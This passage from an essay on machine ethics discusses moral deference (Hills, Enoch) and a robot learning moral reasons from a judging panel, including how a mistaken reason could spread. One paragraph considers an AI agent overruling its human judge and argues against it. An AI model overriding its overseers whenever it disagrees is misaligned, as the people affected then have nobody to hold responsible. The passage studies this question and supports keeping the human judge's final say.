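They present this as a disagreement with Conitzer and colleagues, but the two papers are closer than that suggests, because Conitzer and colleagues make the choice of participants one of the main questions they want social choice theory to address. It is harder to say whether the theory can answer it. A town could vote on whether visitors should have a say, but it would first have to decide whether visitors may take part in that vote.

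Handing moral decisions to someone else may still be an improvement if the people who then make them have to explain their reasons. Baum and Slavkovik's objection to hidden choices applies more strongly to a scoring function trained on thousands of anonymous comparisons than to a panel that publishes a duty and a reason with every correction. Residents can see that the panel voted two to one to put rescue first, and they can ask the dissenting judge why he or she disagreed.

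### Taking reasons on another's word

Even if everyone accepts the panel, the robot still believes that drowning is a reason to help because someone with authority said so. Philosophers call this moral deference. Many think there is something wrong with it in people, which raises the question of whether it is also a problem in a robot.

In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills imagines a woman who begins to wonder whether it is wrong to eat meat. Instead of thinking it through, she asks a reliable friend and believes him when he says it is. She may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she does not understand why. Hills thinks understanding matters because it lets people explain their moral views, draw the right conclusions in new cases and act for the right reasons. In *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), David Enoch replies that refusing to defer can be wrong.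 If a friend is more likely to be right and a mistake would harm other people, someone who relies on her own judgement puts those people at greater risk for the sake of her own understanding.

The judge gives the robot a reason as well as a verdict, telling it that it should have rescued the man because he was drowning. The robot can then cite that fact and apply the rule to the next person who is drowning. But it has only a limited understanding of the reason. It has no rule for someone trapped in a burning car, whereas a person who understood why drowning matters would see at once that the same concern applies.

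The robot also cannot recognise a bad reason. Suppose the judge mistakenly reports that the robot should have rescued the man because he was wearing a red coat. A child given this reason would probably ask what the coat had to do with it. The robot, if it can register the colour of people's clothes, will add the rule and start pulling people in red coats towards the shore.

Whether this matters depends on why deference is thought to be wrong. If the problem is that a person who defers deserves less credit or fails to develop a good character, it hardly applies to the machine Jahn and colleagues want, which only has to behave as if it were a moral agent. Enoch's argument even gives a reason for a robot to defer, since its own moral judgement would be much less reliable than a good judge's.

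An agent that doesn't understand its reasons still cannot help catch the judge's mistakes. A language model inside GRACE might do better than the bridge robot, because it could point out that the red coat seems irrelevant. Jahn and colleagues leave room for such challenges while giving the advisor the final say. This seems right, because an agent that could overrule the judge whenever it disagreed would in effect be its own judge, and the people affected by it would have nobody to hold responsible. But a stubborn judge who hears challenges to their own corrections can repeat the mistake. A second panel could review challenges, as a court of appeal reviews the decisions of lower courts.

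The judge may also be tempted to defer. A committee that oversees thousands of robots could receive more incident reports each day than its members can read, and a language model could draft a correction for each one. If the members approved the drafts without thinking about them, the robots' reasons would come from the model rather than the committee, and the red coat could get through without anyone asking about it.
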